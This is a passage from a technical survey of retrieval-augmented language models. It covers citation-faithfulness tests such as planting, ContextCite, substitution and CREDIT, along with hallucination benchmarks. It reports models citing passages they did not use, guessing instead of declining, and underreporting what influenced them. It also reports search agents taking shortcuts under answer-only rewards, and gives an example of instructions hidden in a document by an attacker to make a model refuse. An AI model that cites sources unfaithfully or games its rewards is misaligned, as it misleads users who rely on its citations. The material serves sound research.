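A developer can also add RETRO's cross-attention to an already trained network. Borgeaud and colleagues did this by training less than 10 percent of the weights on 3 percent of the usual number of training sequences, and the resulting model performed nearly as well as a RETRO model trained from scratch. With retrieval switched off, the network gives the same answers as it did before the addition, so it is a convenient baseline for testing what retrieval changed.

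### Obstacles that supporters of retrieval concede

In *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue that models with retrieval should replace models that rely on their weights alone. They expect models with retrieval to make fewer factual errors and to be easier to check and cheaper to update. They also concede that three obstacles had kept retrieval from wider use.

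Retrieval helps little outside tasks that depend on facts. Retrievers select text that resembles the question in wording or meaning. That works for "What is the capital of Germany?", but the most useful text for a mathematics problem might be a worked solution to a problem on a different topic, and it isn't clear how a retriever would find it.

Asai and colleagues also argue that the retriever and the model interact too little. Usually, the retriever searches once and passes the results to the model, which may fail to use relevant passages, rely on irrelevant ones or generate statements that no passage supports. The researchers also say that long inputs increase the computation needed to run the model "exponentially". For standard attention, the increase is closer to the square of the input length, so doubling the input quadruples the attention computation.

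The last obstacle is infrastructure. Developers had good public software for training ordinary models but little for training a model together with a large index. Without special techniques, a search over billions of vectors could occupy hundreds of GPUs.

The infrastructure problem has eased most. Later in 2024, Shao, Asai and others released MassiveDS, including its text, vectors, index and code, so researchers no longer have to build a trillion-token datastore themselves. MassiveDS uses an existing retriever with existing models, so it doesn't address joint training.

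Asai and colleagues mainly proposed new architectures and joint training to improve the interaction between the retriever and the language model. Interaction has instead improved through search agents such as Search-R1, which influence what they retrieve by writing their own queries. But the checks on Search-R1 showed that an agent often fails to use the results.

Retrieval appears to help less on tasks that need reasoning. MassiveDS raised Llama 2's MMLU score by 3.5 points, and 2.5 of those came from Wikipedia alone. Shao and colleagues suggest that results could well differ with stronger models and better-chosen text.

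### Do current models still need to search?

The models in these experiments are old, and current ones hold far more knowledge in their weights. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this knowledge with AA-Omniscience, which began as 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When the test came out, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An October 2026 version removed questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on that version's leaderboard, at 79 percent (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

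The test also measures what models do when they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{refusals}}$$

The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it answered wrongly, answered partially or declined. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Google's models guess far less, and Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for the slightly older Gemini 4 Argon.

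A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are right. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answered about 12 percent wrongly. That is more than half of the 21 percent it did not get right, so even the most accurate model usually gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one.

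This matters for retrieval because in many current systems the model controls when to search. A model that tends to guess may not search when it lacks the facts, so its answer has no source to check. Searching for every question avoids this, but many of the searches are unnecessary. Even then, the model needs some knowledge to write a good query. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", a standard for connecting models to software. A model that hasn't learned that MCP stands for Model Context Protocol might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

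AA-Omniscience doesn't show how much search would improve these models' answers. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-written summary of another factual test, reports that search tools help. Shao and colleagues' comparison is more exact because it keeps the model the same, but that model, Llama 2, dates from 2023. A current model probably gains less from retrieval on well-known facts, since it gets more of them right without retrieval. It should still gain on recent events and private documents, which its training data could not have included.

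A developer can also give the model the whole text of such documents instead of retrieving a few passages. Current models can handle long inputs well on at least some tests. Huxiu reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 96.2 percent on GraphWalks, a demanding test in which a model must follow links through a network written out in a long input. The test doesn't, however, compare long inputs with retrieval.

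Large collections are too expensive to put in a model's input in full. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, a 100,000-token document costs 80 cents to process the first time and 4 cents each time after that if the provider keeps it in a cache. For a contract or a medical file, giving the model the whole document may be simpler and more reliable than building an index. Processing all of MassiveDS would cost about $11.5 million per question, if a model could accept that much text.

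Answers are also harder to trace when the input is long. A person can read three retrieved passages in a few minutes and see whether any of them contains the answer. A 100,000-token document is about as long as a novel, and someone who knows that the model received all of it still knows very little about which part it used.

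## Command R+ and its successors: whether a model used the passage it cites

A model that cites sources as it writes can cite a passage that played no part in its answer. Wallat and colleagues designed a test for this that later researchers call planting. The best-known figures on post-rationalization come from this test, but some claims based on it go beyond what it shows.

### The planting test

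If a model chooses its citations by matching words, it should be willing to cite any passage that contains the right words, even an irrelevant one. The test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from several retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The experimenter copies a few words from a cited statement and adds them to the end of a document that the model did not cite for that statement.
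3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered document among its sources.
4. The experimenter checks whether the model now cites the altered document for the same statement.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, gives an example. Asked who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited documents 1 and 2. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and asked again. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with documents 1 and 2.

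### Results for Command R+

Cohere trained Command R+, which has 104 billion weights, to answer from documents and cite them. The model first lists which documents to treat as relevant and which to cite. It then writes a complete answer without citations, and only afterwards writes a version with them.

Wallat and colleagues used questions from Natural Questions and gave the model five short Wikipedia passages for each. They planted words in three kinds of document:

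| Altered document | Tests | Model repeated the statement | Model cited the altered document for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| On the model's list of relevant documents, but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages cover only cases where the model repeated the original statement. Wallat and colleagues discarded the rest because they could not compare citations for two different statements.

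In the test, the model cited up to 57 percent of the altered documents. The paper's abstract reports this as the share of citations that lack faithfulness, but the test doesn't show whether the model's original citations were faithful. In the *Rocky* example, the model may well have used documents 1 and 2.

The difference between 12 and 57 percent is also hard to interpret because the random documents differed in position as well as topic. Wallat and colleagues added them at the end of the list, whereas the other altered documents replaced their originals. Position can affect which sources a model cites. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) gave GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight sources in different orders. It cited the same source in 60 percent of answers when that source came first and 43 percent when it came last. A small Gemini model showed no such effect. If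 Command R+ resembles the OpenAI model, the random documents' position made them less likely to be cited, though probably not by enough to explain most of the gap.

Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered documents contained enough information to produce the answer. They gave the model each of the 273 relevant altered documents it had cited, one at a time, and it produced the original statement in 57 cases (21 percent). When they gave it the documents it had originally cited, it did so in 111 cases (41 percent). The researchers concluded that most altered documents did not contain the claim.

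The 41 percent is surprisingly low. Even with the documents it had cited, the model usually failed to repeat its own statement, so small changes to its input can apparently change its output substantially. Some of the new citations might therefore have appeared even if no words had been planted.

### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, and compared the results with runs in which they planted nothing. They told the model to answer only from five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

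In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. Qwen named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman television episode. Qwen named Ledger again but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there.

To find out how many such citations the planted words caused, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the rate without them:

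$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

The first term is the share of cases in which the model cites the passage with the planted words. The second is the share in which it cites the passage without them.

Such a control matters because a model's citations can vary even when its input doesn't. In *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), GPT-5.4 generated answers twice from identical inputs, and 15 percent of its decisions on whether to cite a particular page changed. Khan and Bhuyan removed this variation by making the model always output the most probable next token.

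The control rate depends on which kind of passage receives the words:

- **A retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite.** Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, so the model gives its original answer, which did not cite the passage. The control rate is zero.
- **A passage from another question.** The experimenter has changed the passage as well as adding words, so the control needs new runs. Across all the models tested, the control rate was 17 in 7,625, or 0.2 percent.
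- **A passage that the answer cited for a different sentence.** If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the control rate is 100 percent, because Khan and Bhuyan selected these passages for already having a citation.

The last case can be very misleading unless the control rate is subtracted. On Natural Questions, Qwen cited 58 of 69 such passages (84 percent) somewhere in its new answer, but it cited all 69 without the planted words. Planting therefore lowered the citation rate by 16 percentage points, although the 84 percent alone would suggest severe post-rationalization. Counting only citations for the sentence that supplied the planted words gives a more sensible effect of 13 percentage points, from none in the control to 9 of 69 after planting.

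Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the same statement, so this mistake doesn't explain their 55 percent. But without a control, they could not tell how much of it came from ordinary variation between runs.

Khan and Bhuyan's main results come from uncited passages, where the control rate is zero. Qwen cited the altered passage for 14.0 percent of sentences on Natural Questions (NQ), 9.1 percent on QAMPARI, 14.8 percent on HAGRID and 2.9 percent on RAGTruth. The combined rate for the first three sets, which use Wikipedia passages, is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and the study can't show which difference lowered the rate.

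### Why 57 percent and 14 percent are not comparable

Both figures concern uncited passages and questions from Natural Questions, so it is tempting to conclude that Qwen cites more faithfully than Command R+. But the two studies measured different things:

| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Command R+, 104 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights |
| Citations | About three documents per statement | Exactly one per sentence |
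| Planted words | A phrase that Command R+ had marked with a citation, typically four tokens | The four consecutive words with the most characters |
| Altered passage | Relevant according to the model, but uncited | Retrieved but uncited |
| Cases in the percentage | Only those where the model repeated the statement | All |
| What counts | A citation for the repeated statement | A citation for the most similar sentence in the new answer |

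The number of citations allowed probably matters a great deal. Command R+ can add the altered document to its list and keep the others, as it did for Carl Weathers, but Qwen has to drop the passage it cited before in order to cite the altered one. A model might add a doubtful source to a list without preferring it to a good one.

Discarding cases also raises the Command R+ figure. Dividing the 273 citations by all 702 tests gives a rate of 39 percent, which narrows the gap from 43 points to 25. Both models would have to be tested under the same rules to show how much of the remaining gap is due to differences between them.

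### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan interpret a moved citation as post-rationalization, but the Heath Ledger example has at least three possible explanations:

- Qwen answered from parametric memory, then cited passage 4 because its words matched the answer.
- Qwen found the answer in passage 1, then cited passage 4 because its words matched.
- Qwen treated passage 4 as evidence. The episode summary mentions Batman and the Joker, and after the change it ends with "Heath Ledger plays the".

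Only the first explanation is post-rationalization as Wallat and colleagues defined it. If the second is right, the answer did come from the retrieved text, but the model cited the wrong passage. If the third is right, the citation was a poor attempt to follow the instruction to use only the passages provided. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this third possibility and suggest checking a sample of cases by hand, which they did not do.

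Their results with random passages provide some evidence on it. "Carl Weathers" at the end of a passage about Nixon gives no information about *Rocky*, and random passages generally offer much less to mistake for evidence. Qwen still cited them after planting, but less often than related ones:

| Question set | Effect of planting, related passage | Effect of planting, random passage |
|---|---|---|
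| NQ | 14.0 points | 10.8 points |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 points | 4.4 points |
| HAGRID | 14.8 points | 7.6 points |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |

Matching words can therefore attract a citation even when the rest of the passage contributes little. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) similarly reports that a Llama model's decision to cite relies heavily on matching names. The higher rates for related passages may mean that the planted words sometimes complete a believable claim, or only that the model prefers to cite passages on the right topic.

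Neither study distinguishes answers the model remembered from answers it read in another passage. One way to do so would be to ask each question without any passages. If Qwen could not name Ledger without them, memory would be an unlikely source. Another way would be to use invented facts. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) replaced real names with fictional ones in one set of questions, so that models could not rely on their training. If citations followed planted words just as often on such questions, the test would be detecting careless citation in general, whether or not the answer came from memory.

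The hardest error to see is a correct citation of a passage that the model didn't use, but the test detects a different error. An altered passage usually doesn't support the claim, so citing it is incorrect, and a careful reader could notice this by opening the passage. Khan and Bhuyan point out that a hurried reader might find the planted words there and be satisfied.

If a model cites wrong passages because of matching words, it is reasonable to suspect that it chooses some of its correct citations the same way, but the test doesn't show how often. Qwen may have answered from memory and cited the passage that matched best even if it kept its original citation, and it may have read the answer in the passage it cited first even if its citation later moved. So the 14 percent is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

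The test shows that a few copied words can change which passage a model cites, even when a better source is available. It also shows that the model didn't need the altered passage to produce the answer, because it had given the same answer before the words were added.

Layout also appears to affect citations. Selvam and Ghosh took pairs of web pages that supported the same fact and rewrote one page of each pair both as plain prose and with headings and lists. GPT-5.4 cited the version with headings and lists about 0.5 times more per answer, while the total number of citations did not increase. The two versions contained the same facts but differed somewhat in wording, so layout may not explain the whole difference.

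### Whether a model should cite what it already knew

Researchers also disagree about whether a model should cite a document that agrees with an answer it gave from memory. Wallat and colleagues argue that it should either leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Buchmann and Gurevych argue that it should cite the supporting documents even then, because the purpose of a citation is to let people verify the statement. By that standard, Qwen's original citation of the article about Ledger was good, whether or not the name came from the article.

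Buchmann and Gurevych tested whether 18 models cited all the documents needed to verify an answer. On questions it answered correctly, GPT-5.2 cited 100 percent of the necessary documents when one was enough, and 87 percent when the question required combining two to four facts. These scores are useful to a reader who only wants to check an answer, but they don't measure whether the model used the documents it cited. A reader would need to know that to tell whether correcting a document will correct the answer.

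Leaving out the citation also has a drawback, because a true statement that the retrieved documents support would then appear without a source. A system could show a supporting document and also label the answer as coming from memory. But the model would generate that label too, so it would need the same kind of testing as the citation.

### Search agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Those researchers used reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many questions and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The agents were rewarded mainly for correct final answers, though R-Search also earned some reward for its search steps, so they lost no reward for citing the wrong passage.

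The table shows how often each model cited an altered passage that it had not cited before, in percent.

| Question set | Original Qwen | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The only statistically significant difference from the original model was R-Search's 3-point increase on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. A drop of that size would halve the rate on NQ, and it is larger than the original rate of 2.9 percent on RAGTruth. The 95 percent confidence intervals include improvements of up to 6.9 points, for Search-R1 on NQ. Training on correct answers clearly did not solve the problem, but it may have helped a little in some cases.

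The test conditions were also unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to run their own searches but here received five fixed passages and had to answer in a new format. They might cite differently when they choose their own searches. Search-R1 also declined to answer 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the original model, so the two models' citation results cover partly different questions.

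In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) studied agents that ran their own searches. They started with an agent with 30 billion weights that had already learned from example searches. They then trained one version with a reward for correct answers alone, and another with an additional reward for facts that its cited pages supported. They compared the agents on difficult questions that all of them could solve, each depending on about ten facts.

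| Agent | Pages cited | Facts supported by cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Additional reward for supported facts | 4.3 | 6.6 |

With the answer-only reward, agents tended to take shortcuts, such as guessing from the last few clues without checking the others. The additional reward discouraged this and raised accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, from 18.9 to 24.8 percent when the agents had room for long searches. But the additional reward depends on whether the cited pages support the facts, so an agent could also earn it by recalling an answer and then searching for pages that agree with it.

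Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training. The trainer would plant words from the agent's answer in an uncited passage and penalize the agent if it then cited that passage. This would take little compute and would not require another model as a judge. However, their test always puts the words at the end of a passage, so an agent could learn to ignore stray phrases there and otherwise cite as before. Planting the words in random places would make that harder. An agent that answered from memory and then cited a passage that supported the answer would still avoid the penalty.

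## ContextCite and CREDIT: finding what an answer depended on

The planting test shows what can attract a citation but little about where the answer came from. A more direct test is to remove part of the text the model received and check whether its answer changes. ContextCite does this for every sentence in the text. CREDIT trains a model to predict the result of such a test and state it along with the answer. The results of both methods are fairly easy to interpret when the model could have found the answer only in the text, and much harder to interpret when it could have answered without the text.

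### ContextCite: removing sentences at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for contributive sources in Worledge and colleagues' sense, but in the text a model received and not in its training data. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random subset of them. Each source has a 50 percent chance of staying.
3. Calculate how probable the model's original answer is, given only what remains.
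4. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from which sources were present. The weight of each source is its score.

If $p$ is the probability of the original answer, and $v_i$ is 1 when source $i$ is present and 0 when it is not, the linear model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The left side uses the logit instead of the probability because the logit has no upper or lower limit. The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets small weights to exactly zero.

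Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant where this year's staff meeting is, and the assistant receives three passages:

- A: "This year's staff meeting is in Leipzig."
- B: "Staff going to the meeting should book trains to Leipzig early."
- C: "The canteen is closed on Mondays."

The assistant answers "Leipzig". With invented probabilities, the runs without passage C look like this:

| Passages present | Probability of "Leipzig" | Logit |
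|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | −4 |
| B | 0.269 | −1 |
| A | 0.881 | 2 |
| A and B | 0.993 | 5 |

Adding A raises the logit by 6 whether or not B is there, adding B raises it by 3, and adding C to any row changes nothing. The scores for A, B and C are therefore 6, 3 and 0, though LASSO would shrink the first two slightly. On the probability scale, A adds 0.86 without B but 0.72 with it, so no single number would describe its effect.

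Three passages have only eight subsets, so an experimenter could try them all. That would be impossible for a 98-sentence text about Antarctica, one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, but 32 random subsets were enough. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of those sentences, and only very slowly with the length of the text.

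The 32 extra runs mean that an explanation takes about 32 times as much compute as the answer. A system can run them in parallel, and only when a user asks for an explanation. The same runs can be reused to explain every statement in the answer.

When Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the sentences that ContextCite scored highest, the original answer became less probable than when they removed sentences chosen by attention weights or by similarity in meaning. They also tested whether ContextCite could find instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document. For one kind of attack, the hidden text got the highest score in 90 of 91 cases. On two much smaller sets, it got the highest score in 90 percent of cases on one and 85 percent on the other.

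In one of the misses, the researchers had inserted text into an article about Tupper Lake, New York, to make the model Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize it. The model refused, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused when the inserted text was removed. A search for passages that support the output would not have found the sentence about the protester, since it doesn't support a refusal.

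ContextCite can also miss a source that the answer depends on indirectly. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence, because the model can calculate the age from the first.

### Duplicates and near-zero scores

In the Leipzig example, each passage added the same amount whatever else was present. That stops being true when several passages state the same fact. Suppose $n$ passages each name Leipzig, and any one of them is enough to raise the logit from −4 to 5. Removing one then matters only if all the others are already gone, which happens with probability $(1/2)^{n-1}$. With enough random subsets, and before LASSO shrinks it, the score of each passage is

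$$w = 9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

A single passage would score 9, two would score 4.5 each, and ten would score about 0.02 each. With ten passages, there is only a 3 percent chance that any of the 32 runs leaves out all of them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues name duplicates as a likely weakness and suggest checking the linear model's predictions against a few extra runs. This should expose the problem when there are two duplicates, but probably not when there are ten, because the answer would stay equally probable in nearly every extra run, as the linear model predicts.

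A near-zero score is therefore ambiguous. In one randomly chosen example, Llama-3-8B read an article about the Australian politician Robert Askin and correctly named his party as the Liberal Party. The highest score for any sentence was 0.04, which corresponds to a 4 percent change in the odds of that answer. Yet the article was relevant, since it mentions "Askin and the Liberals". It may have given the fact in many places, or the model may have known it already, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

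Researchers also disagree about how much credit duplicate passages should get. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes a method called RISE, which credits a passage only for what the model could not recover from the rest of the text. By design, two identical passages would each get little credit. This helps find unique evidence but would confuse a reader who wants to know where the answer appears.

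### Reading dependence from inside the model

MIRAGE needs far fewer runs because it uses the model's internal calculations. The method, introduced in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), first compares the model's predictions for each word of the answer with and without the retrieved text, and picks out the words whose predictions shift most. It then uses gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the input, to find the retrieved words that influenced each of those predictions. On short answers in five languages, its citations agreed with human annotators 79 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the settings. The annotators judged whether a document supported the answer, so this agreement measures plausibility more than faithfulness. MIRAGE also starts by removing the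 retrieved text, so it too can overlook a passage that states information the model had already learned.

ContextCite needs the model's output probabilities, and MIRAGE needs its weights, but many commercial models provide only text. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate network on such a model's prompts and responses to estimate which prompt sentences influenced a given response sentence. They describe the results as observational, not causal. The estimates can suggest which prompt sentence to test, but confirming a causal effect still requires running the test.

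### Changing a fact instead of removing it

Another approach keeps the passage but changes what it states. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917 and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". They then asked the model whom the US fought in World War I. Answering "Taiwan" would mean the model had relied on the passage, while "Germany" would mean it had relied on its memory.

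They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model gave the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gave the substitute. If it answers "Germany" 20 times, "Taiwan" 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/70, or 29 percent. Answers that match neither can be common and strange. When one passage was altered to state that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model translated the name as "the oiled bird".

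For a T5 reader trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5 percent on the training questions but only 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. The answers it gave from memory were therefore mostly ones it had seen in training. On familiar answers, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15 percent with 60 million weights to at least 50 percent with 11 billion. Models trained with worse retrieval also ignored the passage more often, presumably because they had learned that it often lacked the answer.

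After the change, a reader that copies its answer from the passage, like the one in ColBERT-QA, almost never gave the original answer. But at least 15 percent of the time it copied the wrong words, even though it had answered the same questions correctly before.

Longpre and colleagues greatly reduced reliance on memory by adding altered passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer. The ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. Giving the reader model more passages also reduces this reliance. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6 percent on Natural Questions for Fusion-in-Decoder.

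Recent models almost always follow the text they are given. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave models 450 factual questions, each preceded by one sentence stating a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. Some of the questions were obscure, so a model may not have known the right answer. But even on the most popular third of the subjects, four of the five models tested followed the false sentence at least 94 percent of the time.

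Small changes to the setup had a large effect on how often the models followed the sentence. When the models first answered from memory and then saw the same sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed, Claude followed it 85.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0 percent. When told to use their own knowledge, the five models followed it between 6 and 71 percent of the time. A substitution result therefore applies only to a model under particular instructions.

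The 2021 and 2026 figures also come from different tests. Longpre and colleagues swapped a name inside a longer passage whose other details still fit the original answer, which may have made the new name less believable. Jeripity Venkata used a single, confidently worded sentence with nothing around it to contradict it.

### How a Llama model decides to cite

The tests so far concern the answer. Van Dort and Heuss studied what inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct determines whether it adds a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." and the irrelevant one was a similar sentence about something else.

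They then used activation patching, which copies some of the network's intermediate results (activations) from one run into the other. To measure the effect, they compared how strongly the model favoured an opening bracket, which would start a citation, over a full stop, which would end the sentence without one. If $L$ is the logit of the bracket minus that of the full stop, the score for a patch is

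$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}{L_{\text{relevant}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

If the difference is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one, a patch that raises the difference from −4 to 0 scores 0.5, meaning it restored half the tendency to cite.

Changing the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The question is identical in both runs, but these activations differ because they also carry information from the preceding document. They apparently marked "Uganda" as a name that had already appeared there. From that word, the decision passed through many components in the middle layers. Disabling one of them removed more than 60 percent of the tendency to cite, but no single component could produce a citation.

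The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the decisive drivers of the citation, as one would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may be a partly separate process that runs alongside answering. Consistent with this, when they strengthened the components involved in citing by 20 percent, the model added more than 90 percent of the citations it had wrongly left out, with almost no change to its answers.

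This gives a possible mechanism for the planting results, in which a few matching words could attract a citation. But the evidence comes from one model with eight billion weights, and the patching covered only questions with the same sentence structure and a clear difference between the two runs. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much answering and citing overlap. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a model that checked for the name "Uganda" would have behaved the same way as one that checked for the fact. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would help distinguish the two.

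### CREDIT: teaching a model to report its dependence

If nothing ties a model's citations to what its answer depended on, training might create the tie. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, first measured how well existing models report this dependence. They gave a model a question along with a suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They then asked the question four more times without the suggestion and sorted the cases:

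- The suggestion was influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it, and at most once in the four runs without it.
- It was non-influential if the model didn't give the suggested answer, or gave it at least three times in the four runs without the suggestion.
- They left out cases in between.

Each model also had to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information it had relied on, or "none". The score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions the model names and the share of non-influential ones it leaves out. A model that always writes "none" gets 0 percent on the first and 100 percent on the second, so it scores 0.50, the same as guessing.

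Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. The table shows some of these models, with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for comparison.

| Model | Named the suggestion when influential | Named it when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
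| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B with CREDIT | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

These scores cover suggestions from users, not retrieved passages. Qwen3-8B's behaviour on a smaller test suggests that models may treat the two differently. Before training, it never named an influential user suggestion, but it named 94 percent of influential search results and 49 percent of non-influential ones. A frontier model that fails to mention a user's influence might likewise credit passages that didn't influence its answer, but the study doesn't show whether any do.

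To improve the reports, Zhou and colleagues used CREDIT, a training method that needs no human labels. They took a model's own responses, replaced only the final line with the correct one according to the removal test, and trained the model on the result. On 105 questions with user suggestions, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The table shows a smaller gain, to 0.79, because it covers a larger set that includes a kind of question absent from training.

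A user could achieve some of that gain without help by naming the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it. This rule scores between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model and question set. On the harder test, which includes only answers that agree with the suggestion, the rule can only score 0.50. Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77 on that test, so it had learned something about its own dependence that the user could not see.

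Zhou and colleagues trained another copy of the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its written reasoning. It scored 0.74 there, but the improvement did not carry over to the final line, the part the user reads, where it still scored 0.50. Training only on user suggestions made the model worse at reporting its dependence on search results, lowering its score from 0.72 to 0.53. The full method trained on four kinds of information, including passages. On passages from another benchmark, written to argue for wrong answers, it raised the score from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Before training, the model had tended to credit such passages even when they made no difference to its answer.

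### When memory and the passage are each enough

Suppose a model knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and also receives a passage that states it. Removing the passage leaves the answer unchanged:

| | Passage present | Passage removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in the model's weights | "Berlin" | "Berlin" |
| Fact not in the weights | "Berlin" | A guess, or no answer |

By the removal test, the answer depended on neither the passage nor the model's memory, because deleting either one would leave the other to produce "Berlin". In practice, an experimenter can easily delete a passage but not a fact in the weights, so the test tends to make the passage look unimportant and memory look like the source by default.

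ContextCite would give this passage a score near zero, and CREDIT would train the model to write "none". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that "non-influential" means only that the answer did not measurably change, so the model may still have used the information internally.

There is some evidence that models use the passage in such cases. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and labels each answer as coming from memory or from the supplied text. When memory and the text both contained the answer, the probe labelled 87.1 percent of answers as coming from the text. When the text was irrelevant, it labelled 92 percent as coming from memory, so it was not just detecting that some text was present. But it was less accurate when an unrelated passage contained the answer's words, which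 suggests it relied partly on matching words. A probe can also show only that information is present in the activations, not that the model used it to choose the answer.

Substitution gives another result that the removal test misses. If an experimenter changes "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the passage, a recent model will probably answer "Bonn", judging by the figures for Claude and GPT-5.5. The same passage can therefore make no difference when it is removed and decide the answer when it is changed. There is no contradiction, because the tests ask different things:

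| Test | Likely answer | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the passage | "Berlin" | The model could answer without it |
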